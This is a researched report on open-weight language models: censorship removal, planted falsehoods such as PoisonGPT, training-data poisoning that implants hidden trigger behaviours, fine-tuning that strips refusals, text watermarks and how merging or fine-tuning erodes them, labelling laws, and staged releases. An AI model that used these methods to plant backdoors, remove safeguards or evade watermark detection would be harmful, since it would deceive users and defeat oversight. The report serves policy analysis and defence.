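In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. According to The Decoder, its staff identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship. They paired questions on these topics with factual answers and trained R1 on them. In an example from eWeek, the models were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation.

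Perplexity reports that it checked R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and that the model's maths and reasoning were unharmed. Naseh and colleagues independently tested how the model handles sensitive topics. They put all 10,030 of their questions to it and found neither refusals nor stock statements.

The researchers were less impressed by R1 1776's accuracy. They had also used a prompting technique to get the original R1 to answer most of the questions, and they asked two OpenAI models to judge which version was more accurate on 600 of them. One judge preferred the original R1 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to one of the judges, he was neither. The comparison has weaknesses, since the judges were language models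 and the researchers were testing their own technique against Perplexity's. Still, it suggests that a model retrained to answer questions it once refused can answer them incorrectly.

Methods that take less work remove even less. Many people download "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights to suppress refusals, but *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that such models still show a bias about Taiwan that varies with the script. A model that never refuses can still present one government's view as settled fact, and it may mislead users more because they believe it is uncensored.

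Researchers disagree about how much slant products inherit from the Chinese models they are built on. CEPA, an American think tank, quotes a Swedish-funded study of models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese ones, which concluded that "none were completely free of Chinese information guidance". CTGT, an American AI company, reached a more hopeful conclusion after training a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation, and comparing the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti reports that the DeepSeek model's answer denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that evidence showed China had held people in them.

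Both findings may be right. Someone who fine-tunes a Chinese model starts with all its weights, including whatever produces the slant. In distillation, the new model learns only from the examples it receives, and CTGT designed its model for finance. DeepSeek's own distilled models censored almost nothing in the tests by Naseh and colleagues, which supports this explanation. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, so it has an interest in the result.

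Few developers seem to have built on Perplexity's correction. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 285 fine-tuned versions of the original R1 but only 11 of R1 1776, which had 57,030 downloads in a month. R1's head start and fame may explain part of the difference. A developer making a coding tool would also have little reason to switch. But someone whose product answers history questions might never find out a better version exists. As Tse and colleagues point out, a correction to an open model helps only those who choose to adopt it.

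Corrections also go out of date. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, three months after R1 1776, and anyone who moved to the newer model got its stricter censorship. Correcting it would have meant repeating the retraining on a model of about 700 billion parameters, which Naseh and colleagues consider beyond the means of academic researchers. Perplexity had the money and a commercial reason to do this once, but nobody is obliged to do it for each release.

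People can retrain an open model to add bias as well as to remove it. John Mark Dougan wanted to train CopyCop's models on Russian state news, and he would presumably also see that as correcting them.

### Planted falsehoods

Someone other than the original developer can also add a slant to an open model and pass the result off as the original. In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

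On a standard benchmark, the edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original, so someone who checked only the score would have had no reason to suspect the edit. The demonstration did not show that the false claim would reach many people. Mithril was also working on a product to certify where models come from. Downloading from the developer's verified account and checking that the files match would prevent this trick, but would not help if the developer had planted the falsehood.

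Naseh and colleagues showed that a modifier can plant censorship of a whole subject almost as easily. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples, then repeated the process with 30 of R1's censored responses about Taiwan mixed in. The second model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in maths and science hardly changed. With only ten censored responses in the mix, it still censored 82% of the questions. However, the model also began to censor other subjects related to China, and it sometimes skipped its written reasoning on unrelated science questions, which might have alerted a careful tester.

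Someone can also plant material before a model exists, by publishing it where developers collect training text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. The behaviour was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish when given a certain phrase. In a *Nature Medicine* study that year, which was more relevant to public knowledge, researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model then made more harmful medical claims but did as well as a clean one on standard medical tests.

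These attacks on training text also threaten closed models, because their developers collect text from the web too. Open release lets people tamper with a finished model and republish it, as Mithril did. It also lets outsiders look for tampering, but they would need some idea of what to look for. Someone who asked PoisonGPT about vaccines, elections and wars would not have found the false claim about the moon.

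### Many models with similar answers

LeCun compared a choice of AI assistants to a choice of newspapers. The comparison works less well if the assistants mostly write the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do, using requests that have many good answers. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

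The same thing happened with other requests. On a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, answers by different models averaged between 71% and 82% similarity, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were among the closest pairs, although V3 is an open Chinese model and GPT-4o is a closed American one. Models may resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's output. A school that replaces ChatGPT with an open model might therefore gain more control over its costs and its pupils' data, but its pupils might still get much the same advice on their essays.

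A model's country of origin obviously affects its answers about Taiwan. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three places, mostly suited to the audience in the developer's own country. A Chinese or American model may therefore give full answers on a subject missing from a Russian model's answers, so someone who asks all three will learn more than someone who asks one.

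This is a benefit of having many developers, but it does not depend entirely on open weights, because people can also compare ChatGPT with Claude or use DeepSeek's website. Open weights help most where no company offers what a community wants, as with the New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own speech models. They also prevent a provider or a government from taking one of the options away. Most people will probably not ask three models the same question, though, so much depends on which one their phone or search engine uses by default.

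### The same faults in closed models

Chinese state influence also reaches closed American models. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers link this to state media in the training text. Fortune (2026) notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. State media publish a great deal of text, and developers collect it for training. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites a test in which 15 of 17 chat models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English.

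Withholding weights would not reduce this kind of bias, and it would make the causes harder to study. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that when a closed model avoids a question, outsiders can't tell whether its developer trained it to do so or a filter blocked the answer. Researchers could find out with R1 by running the weights without DeepSeek's filters.

A closed provider can also change its chatbot's answers overnight without telling anyone. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X, including questions about sport. The company said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted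 much longer.

Apps that run open models have a similar weakness. The company behind a homework assistant, for example, can give the model hidden instructions that pupils cannot see. Publishing the weights protects people who run the model themselves or choose a host they trust. Everyone else benefits only if researchers or journalists test the model and people hear about the results.

### What inspection can reveal

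The most useful thing about having a model's weights today may be that they stay the same. If a historian finds a slanted answer in a downloaded model, another historian can ask that model the same question five years later. Closed providers update and retire their models, so a finding about one may become impossible to check.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a basic version trained only to predict text and a finished version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained the basic version until its activations matched those of the finished version on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. The difference was largest on politically sensitive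 questions about China. The same procedure found no unusual difference on those questions between two versions of Meta's Llama 2.

This is good evidence that Alibaba's later training, and not just Qwen's initial training text, changed how the model handles these subjects. It does not show who wanted the change or why. The method also requires the developer to publish the basic version, and because it compares groups of questions, researchers have to think of the right group. They knew to test questions about China, but a single planted falsehood about a local politician would be much harder to find.

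No current method can list everything a model has learned and mark what is false. A model's activations can show that it treats one subject differently from others, but someone still has to check its answers against the facts. Tracing a slant to its source would also require the training data, which did not come with any of the Chinese models in these tests.

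## Whether safeguards and AI-content labels survive once weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters around it and, with a little more work, remove its refusals. Developers and researchers have therefore looked for protections that stay in the weights. The best of these can keep knowledge of a technical subject out of a model through extensive retraining, but they do little against deception. Hidden labels that identify a model's text as AI-generated also tend to weaken when people modify the model in ordinary ways.

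### How long refusals last

Developers can publish filters alongside an open model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable them. A model's refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the weights, though further training can still undo them.

Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. In each step, a program shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. People who invent a new defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Several hundred steps is a low barrier, since even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

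People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode them. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open model to explain homework in a friendlier tone might also make the model more willing to write a smear, and might never find out unless it repeated the safety tests.

Safeguards in open models still have some use. Many people never touch the weights and instead use an open model through an app or a hosting company, which can keep the filters running. A teenager who asks such an app for a fake news story about a classmate may get a refusal and give up, but an organised group like CopyCop can use an altered model instead.

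### Why filtering training data does little against persuasion

The most durable defence so far is to stop a model from learning something in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). For some models, they first removed documents about the subject. In the stricter version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the milder version, a small language model also reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

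The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of the missing knowledge. They still substantially resisted training on the missing material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled a competing defence.

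O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They suspect that the main obstacle for attackers is finding good training material. The research dataset they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests.

A propagandist doesn't face this obstacle, because partisan articles, adverts and political speeches are widely available online. John Mark Dougan could also ask a state news agency for more.

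It is also unclear what a developer would filter out. Knowledge of a laboratory technique comes from a fairly small set of documents, so removing them leaves the model without that knowledge. A model learns to argue from much of its training data, including newspaper columns, court judgments, product reviews and quarrels on web forums. Without those it would probably be bad at ordinary writing too. The most persuasive models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues made the most factual claims, so the developer might also have to remove facts about housing and immigration.

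Experiments with toxic text support the same conclusion. Two other research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful writing from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. A model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because these require no precise knowledge. Deception seems closer to a propensity than to knowledge of biology, since a model that can write a true account of a council meeting can also write a false one.

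Removing conspiracy theories from the training data could backfire. A model that had never read the claim that vaccines cause autism might be worse at answering a worried father who had just heard it.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model processes the subject helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Similarly, even if a developer removed every mention of a local politician from the training data, someone running a smear campaign could paste the politician's biography into their request.

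Some researchers have proposed going further and training models on false information about dangerous procedures. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with invented biology and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. It would also be an odd way to protect public knowledge, because it plants falsehoods in a model that people use to look things up.

### How a text watermark works

If developers cannot stop an open model from writing propaganda, they might at least make its text recognisable. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe a well-known kind of watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It works like this:

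1. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the preceding text with a secret key to select part of the vocabulary. The selected tokens are the "green list", and γ is their share of the vocabulary. The list looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes as the text goes on.
2. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score that the model has given each green token.
3. The program picks the next token using the altered scores, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.
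4. Later, someone with the key works out the green list for each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

Suppose "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, and only "large" is green. With δ = 2, the odds of "large" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the program picks it 88% of the time instead of 50%. Readers are unlikely to notice. When only one word fits, the bonus rarely changes the choice, so mathematics is harder to watermark than an essay.

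In text without the watermark, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by chance. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green at each step and 140 green tokens in the text,

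z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a count this high in roughly one text in 100 million.

Short texts are much harder to judge. A 20-token comment with the same proportion of green tokens has 14, which gives a z of only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked comments of that length would have at least as many. Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, about half of the new tokens will be green by chance, so the green count falls to around 120 and z to 2.8.

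Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks each token, and can leave out the watermarking program that changes the scores. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that a watermark for an open model therefore has to be in the weights, so that the model favours green tokens without a separate program.

### Watermarks built into the weights

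Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights by training a copy of the model to imitate the original's watermarked output. Another method, GaussMark, adds a secret pattern of small changes to some of the weights. Its detector checks whether a text fits that pattern better than chance would explain.

Gloaguen and colleagues applied both to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and then changed the model in ways that are common among people who share open models. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. Under that setting, the detectors caught these shares of the model's texts:

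| Change to the model | Trained by imitation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

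The detectors flag 5% of unmarked texts, so a rate of 5% would mean that the watermark had disappeared. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so small differences mean little. Still, compressing a model just to fit it on a laptop usually preserves the watermark, while someone who fine-tunes the model may destroy most of the signal without meaning to.

Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, often to get one model with the skills of each. The test in the table was harsher than most real merges, since people normally merge models that all descend from the watermarked release. But merging is common, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) reports that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

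Researchers tried to make a watermark that survives model merging. During training, they repeatedly simulated merging the watermarked model with the original, and adjusted the weights so that the merged version would still carry the watermark. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. It also helped merged models recover some of the watermark signal that the models they were made from had lost in fine-tuning.

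Fine-tuning remains the harder problem. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a subject such as maths, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% for text on that subject and 28–40% for text on others. These rates are for a stricter detector, which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. A propagandist who fine-tunes a model on partisan news would therefore weaken the watermark most in that kind of text.

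More training on watermarked text may help a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues taught a small model the watermark from the start, using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, they could still detect 96% of its texts, compared with 66% for the usual method. After as much fine-tuning on general web text, the gain was much smaller (79% compared with 73%). They warn that this approach would be expensive for full-sized models.

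Bakshi and colleagues add the OpenStamp watermark without retraining the whole model. They alter only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. Passages with similar meanings use similar green lists, which helps the watermark survive rewording. After another language model had paraphrased the texts, they could still identify 91% of those from Llama 2 7B and 79% of those from Mistral 7B, with a false alarm rate of 1%. This partly answers Harris's worry that people would use open models to reword watermarked text. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers left detection near 100% for news-style text but reduced it to about 70% for replies to instructions. Fine-tuning on general web text weakened the watermark further.

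OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original final layer secret, because anyone who had it could compare the two versions and find the watermark. It therefore cannot protect models whose unmarked weights are already public, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and a propagandist who wants unmarked text could use one of those. Only the developer can run the detector, so a newspaper would have to send it any letter it wanted to check. The detector's score also has no fixed false alarm rate, because typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source.

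Suppose an editor has a watermark detector with a 1% false alarm rate and receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by a model. If the watermark is intact and the detection rate is 98%, the editor will catch 98 of the generated letters and wrongly suspect nine real people. If fine-tuning has cut the detection rate to 20%, the editor will catch only 20, and the same nine people will make up almost a third of those flagged. The other 80 generated letters will get through, and they may even seem more trustworthy than before if the editor assumes that a letter without a watermark must be from a person.

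### What the EU and China require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The developer of an open model could invoke that condition by arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a text watermark survive fine-tuning.

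The Act also requires some visible labels. The European Commission's press notice *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it or had editorial control. A newspaper does not have to label articles that a model drafts and an editor checks. A propaganda site could claim the same exception by naming an invented editor.

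The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can comply. Signatories generally have to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark. Text that people can copy and paste has nowhere to carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens. Because text watermarks can be less reliable, signatories are allowed to restrict the detector to verified experts, which could exclude the editor of a small newspaper.

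Closed models have begun to change as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, and that other signatories would use their own watermarks. Some critics objected that influencing a model's word choice must worsen its writing. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the code's drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, so the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that. The tweets that an operator in Kenya produced with Claude in batches of 50 would probably need no watermark individually, though together they ran to thousands of words.

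For open models, the main legal duty falls on whoever provides the finished AI system. If a company builds a homework assistant on Qwen, it must make sure the assistant's answers are marked as AI-generated. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, could sign the code voluntarily, and the code encourages model developers to make compliance easier for companies that build on their models. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marking in the weights during training. That would save the homework company some work, and the company would have a legal reason to keep the watermark, but someone using the same model to deceive people would want to remove it. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata, as IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out, but a propagandist can ignore that ban.

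China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add visible labels to several kinds of AI-generated content, including chatbot text, and hidden labels to file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. They give the authorities power over platforms and AI services in China, but metadata is lost when someone copies text out of a file, and a model running on a private computer can still generate text without a label.

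Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, list the lack of enforceable labelling as a risk of open-weight release, and expect it to make large-scale manipulation cheaper and harder to trace. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was built from, which may help to enforce licences. But this requires access to the weights, which a newspaper editor does not have when checking whether a letter was written by AI.

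Labelling laws will mostly identify text from people who are not trying to hide its origin. That still has some value, because a teacher or a reader may want to know that a model wrote an essay or a product guide, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

### Authenticating people and institutions

Another approach is to mark genuine text. A government office or a newspaper can attach a digital signature to whatever it publishes. Its software creates the signature from the exact text and a secret key. A reader's software can then use a matching public key to check that the text came from the key's owner and that nobody has changed it. No language model can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so this works even if AI developers do nothing, whether their models are open or closed.

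Signatures help most against impersonation. If a fake website copied a real newspaper's name and design, the missing signature could expose it. But DC Weekly was an invented newspaper and could have signed every article with its own key. Readers could then have confirmed that the articles came from DC Weekly, but not learned that Russians ran it. A signature also does not show that a text is true or that a person wrote it. When someone pastes a signed article into a message, the signature is usually not copied, so the recipient has to check the publisher's site.

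Institutions lose little by signing, since they already publish under their own names, but individuals may lose a lot. A nurse who writes to a newspaper about conditions at the local hospital, for example, might be fired if her name came out. Requiring every letter writer to prove their identity would stop many people posing as nurses, but it would also keep some real nurses from writing.

A trusted organisation could reduce part of this problem by giving each resident of a town a credential that proves they live there without revealing who they are. If the council accepted only one letter about closing the library with each credential, someone who wanted to send four hundred letters would need four hundred credentials. The council still would not know who or what had written each letter, because a resident might have asked a model for help, but it would have a better idea of how many residents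 held each view.

But whoever issued the credentials would probably need to see identity documents, which could shut out people who have none. Some residents might sell or lend their credentials, and a government that controlled the system could withdraw them from its critics. A poor design might also let officials link a person's posts to one another or to a name. Gladstein's dissident runs an open model so that nobody can see her plans, and she would lose much of that protection if she had to identify herself before publishing anything. Watermarks preserve more anonymity because they can identify the model without identifying the user. Anthropic's watermark, for instance, carries no information about the person or the conversation.

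Newspapers have an older way to protect someone like the nurse. A reporter confirms who she is, and the paper prints her letter without her name. This requires no new technology, but it takes a reporter's time, and a town without a newspaper has nobody to do it.

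## Staged, gated and researcher-only access

Few protections survive once a model's weights are public, so a developer has the most influence before then, when it decides who can use the model and in what form. OpenAI widened access to GPT-2 in steps in 2019, Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers in 2023, and the Chinese company Z.AI let selected partners test GLM-5.3 before anyone else in August 2026. The weights of all three models became available to everyone, GPT-2's after nine months, GLM-5.3's after two weeks, and LLaMA's after about a week, against Meta's wishes.

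### What each form of access allows

The forms of release differ in what people receive, what the developer can still see or stop, and what outsiders can study:

| Form | Who gets what | What the developer can see or stop | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff use the model | Everything | Staff can study anything, but outsiders learn only what the developer publishes |
| Hosted access | The public sends requests and gets answers | Requests and accounts; it can refuse, ban or withdraw the model | Tests of slant, accuracy and persuasion |
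| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train a variant that stays on the developer's servers | Training examples as well as requests; it can delete the variant | Tests of what further training does, within the methods on offer |
| Researcher-only access | Approved people study the model closely, for instance by reading its activations | Who they are and, on its own servers, what they run | Finding where a slant comes from; testing the model without its refusals |
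| Gated download | Approved people get a copy of the weights | Who has a copy, but not what they do with it | Almost everything that public weights allow, but only for approved people |
| Delayed publication | The public gets hosted access first and the weights later | Everything until the weights come out | Hosted tests first, unrestricted study later |
| Full publication | Anyone gets the weights | Only public traces, such as altered versions on Hugging Face | Anyone can study and alter the model and repeat other people's work |

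With hosted access, a developer can refuse a request, close an account or change which model answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for signs of hacking and pass risky requests to a less capable model. A developer could treat suspected propaganda the same way, but propaganda is harder to recognise than hacking. A request for a moving letter about a library closure might come from a propagandist or from someone who uses the library.

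Hosted fine-tuning has already been useful for research on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train the version of GPT-4o that picked the most persuasive of several drafts. They could do this only because OpenAI offered a suitable method and allowed the work.

Researcher-only access lets a few approved people study a model in much more depth, for example by examining its activations and earlier versions. A historian who had noticed a slant in the model might use this access to find out which stage of training introduced it. But other historians would also need approval to check the finding, and the developer could retire the model before they got it.

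A gated download solves part of this problem because each approved person keeps a copy. Hugging Face lets developers require people to fill in a form before they can download a model's files. On one demonstration page, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, visitors must log in and accept conditions, and someone then reviews each request by hand.

### GPT-2: nine months of stages

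OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might misuse it. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI changed its position and began what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

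OpenAI could not take back any of these four separate models. But each was only somewhat stronger than the last, so the public could get used to weaker models first, and OpenAI could watch for misuse before publishing the next.

Meanwhile, four American research organisations studied the full model under a legal agreement. OpenAI asked Cornell University to investigate whether the model's text could deceive people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after fine-tuning.

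The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which of the model's articles readers saw, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of output from the three larger versions out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

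The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. It published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that this would help people evade it.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone had misused the published versions. Withholding GPT-2 also became less useful as others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Others had released larger models by November. OpenAI completed its plan partly to give future developers an example of a full staged release.

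The stages gave researchers time to study deception before the strongest version came out, which is more than most later releases have done. But OpenAI never specified what would make it stop, and in August said only that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. The partners then found that people believed the text and that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI published the strongest version. That may have been the right decision, but because OpenAI set no rule in advance, nobody can tell what result would have stopped the release.

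### LLaMA: a leak from approved researchers

Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weights themselves, so a single recipient could turn the restricted release into a public one. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, whether on purpose or because someone steals their laptop. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.4%. With 1,000 recipients it is

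1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers run experiments there. But it can then watch their work, which may deter anyone investigating the developer. It also has to pay for the computing, or charge for it and exclude researchers who cannot afford it. A gated download gives researchers more independence, but a developer that offers one to many people should expect the weights to leak.

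### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights last

The release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a developer widening access to a single model in steps, although Z.AI staged it because the model was good at hacking, not because it might deceive people. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI explains that it had added examples of software flaws to the model's training. Z.AI expected the model to get better at finding such flaws, but was surprised by how quickly the model also learned to plan complete attacks. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks, the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

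On 14 August 2026 Z.AI gave the model to selected partners and postponed publishing the weights by about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes these partners as security organisations that used the model in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI had also added software to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. These controls work on Z.AI's servers, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

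Z.AI announced the public weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, after what it called two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, dates the files to 25 August. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the ongoing requirement at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations register to use the models most capable of hacking.

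Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of model weights. Concordia AI has an interest in the subject, since it works with Z.AI on rules for open models. But the delay set a precedent in a country whose developers now produce most of the leading open models.

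The two-week evaluation was weaker as a safety test. Before it was complete, Z.AI had already announced roughly when it would publish the weights. The model card published with them, *GLM-5.3*, gives long lists of benchmark scores and test settings but no results from the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the partners could have stopped the release. Two weeks would also be too short to test whether people persuaded by the model still held their new opinions a month later.

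### Two schemes for matching access to risk

Concordia AI and Z.AI have since written a general framework for open models, in which Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would still be broadly acceptable after someone had removed its refusals or fine-tuned it to do harm. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. A red-zone model has crossed one of the framework's red lines, which include large-scale persuasion, and the developer should suspend or postpone its release.

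To decide where a model belongs, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what it could do after skilled modification. These factors increase a society's exposure to harm, which the developer weighs against the society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from that harm. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues call it a holistic judgement. Resilience includes people's ability to recognise misinformation, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with strong local newspapers and good media education but not in one without them.

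This makes sense for a hosted service, which a company can withhold from a particular country, but it is hard to apply to published weights, which become available in every country at once. If the developer uses its home country as the standard, it may expose people elsewhere to more deception than their institutions can handle. If it uses the least resilient country, it might never publish a capable model. Tse and colleagues do not explain how a developer should choose between these standards.

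The framework also leaves out systemic risks, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse. It does cover large-scale manipulation and faults that spread from one model to many products. But a gradual loss of trust in letters, reviews and news, to which many models contribute, could easily fall outside it. Tse and colleagues partly address this gap. They warn that small risks from successive releases can add up, and ask developers to review the total periodically.

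Restricted access makes the risk from yellow-zone models tolerable, but that protection disappears if the developer later publishes the weights. A developer should therefore complete a staged release only if the model would by then qualify for the green zone. The stages may provide evidence that it does, or give schools, newspapers and social networks time to prepare, but they do not make the published model safer.

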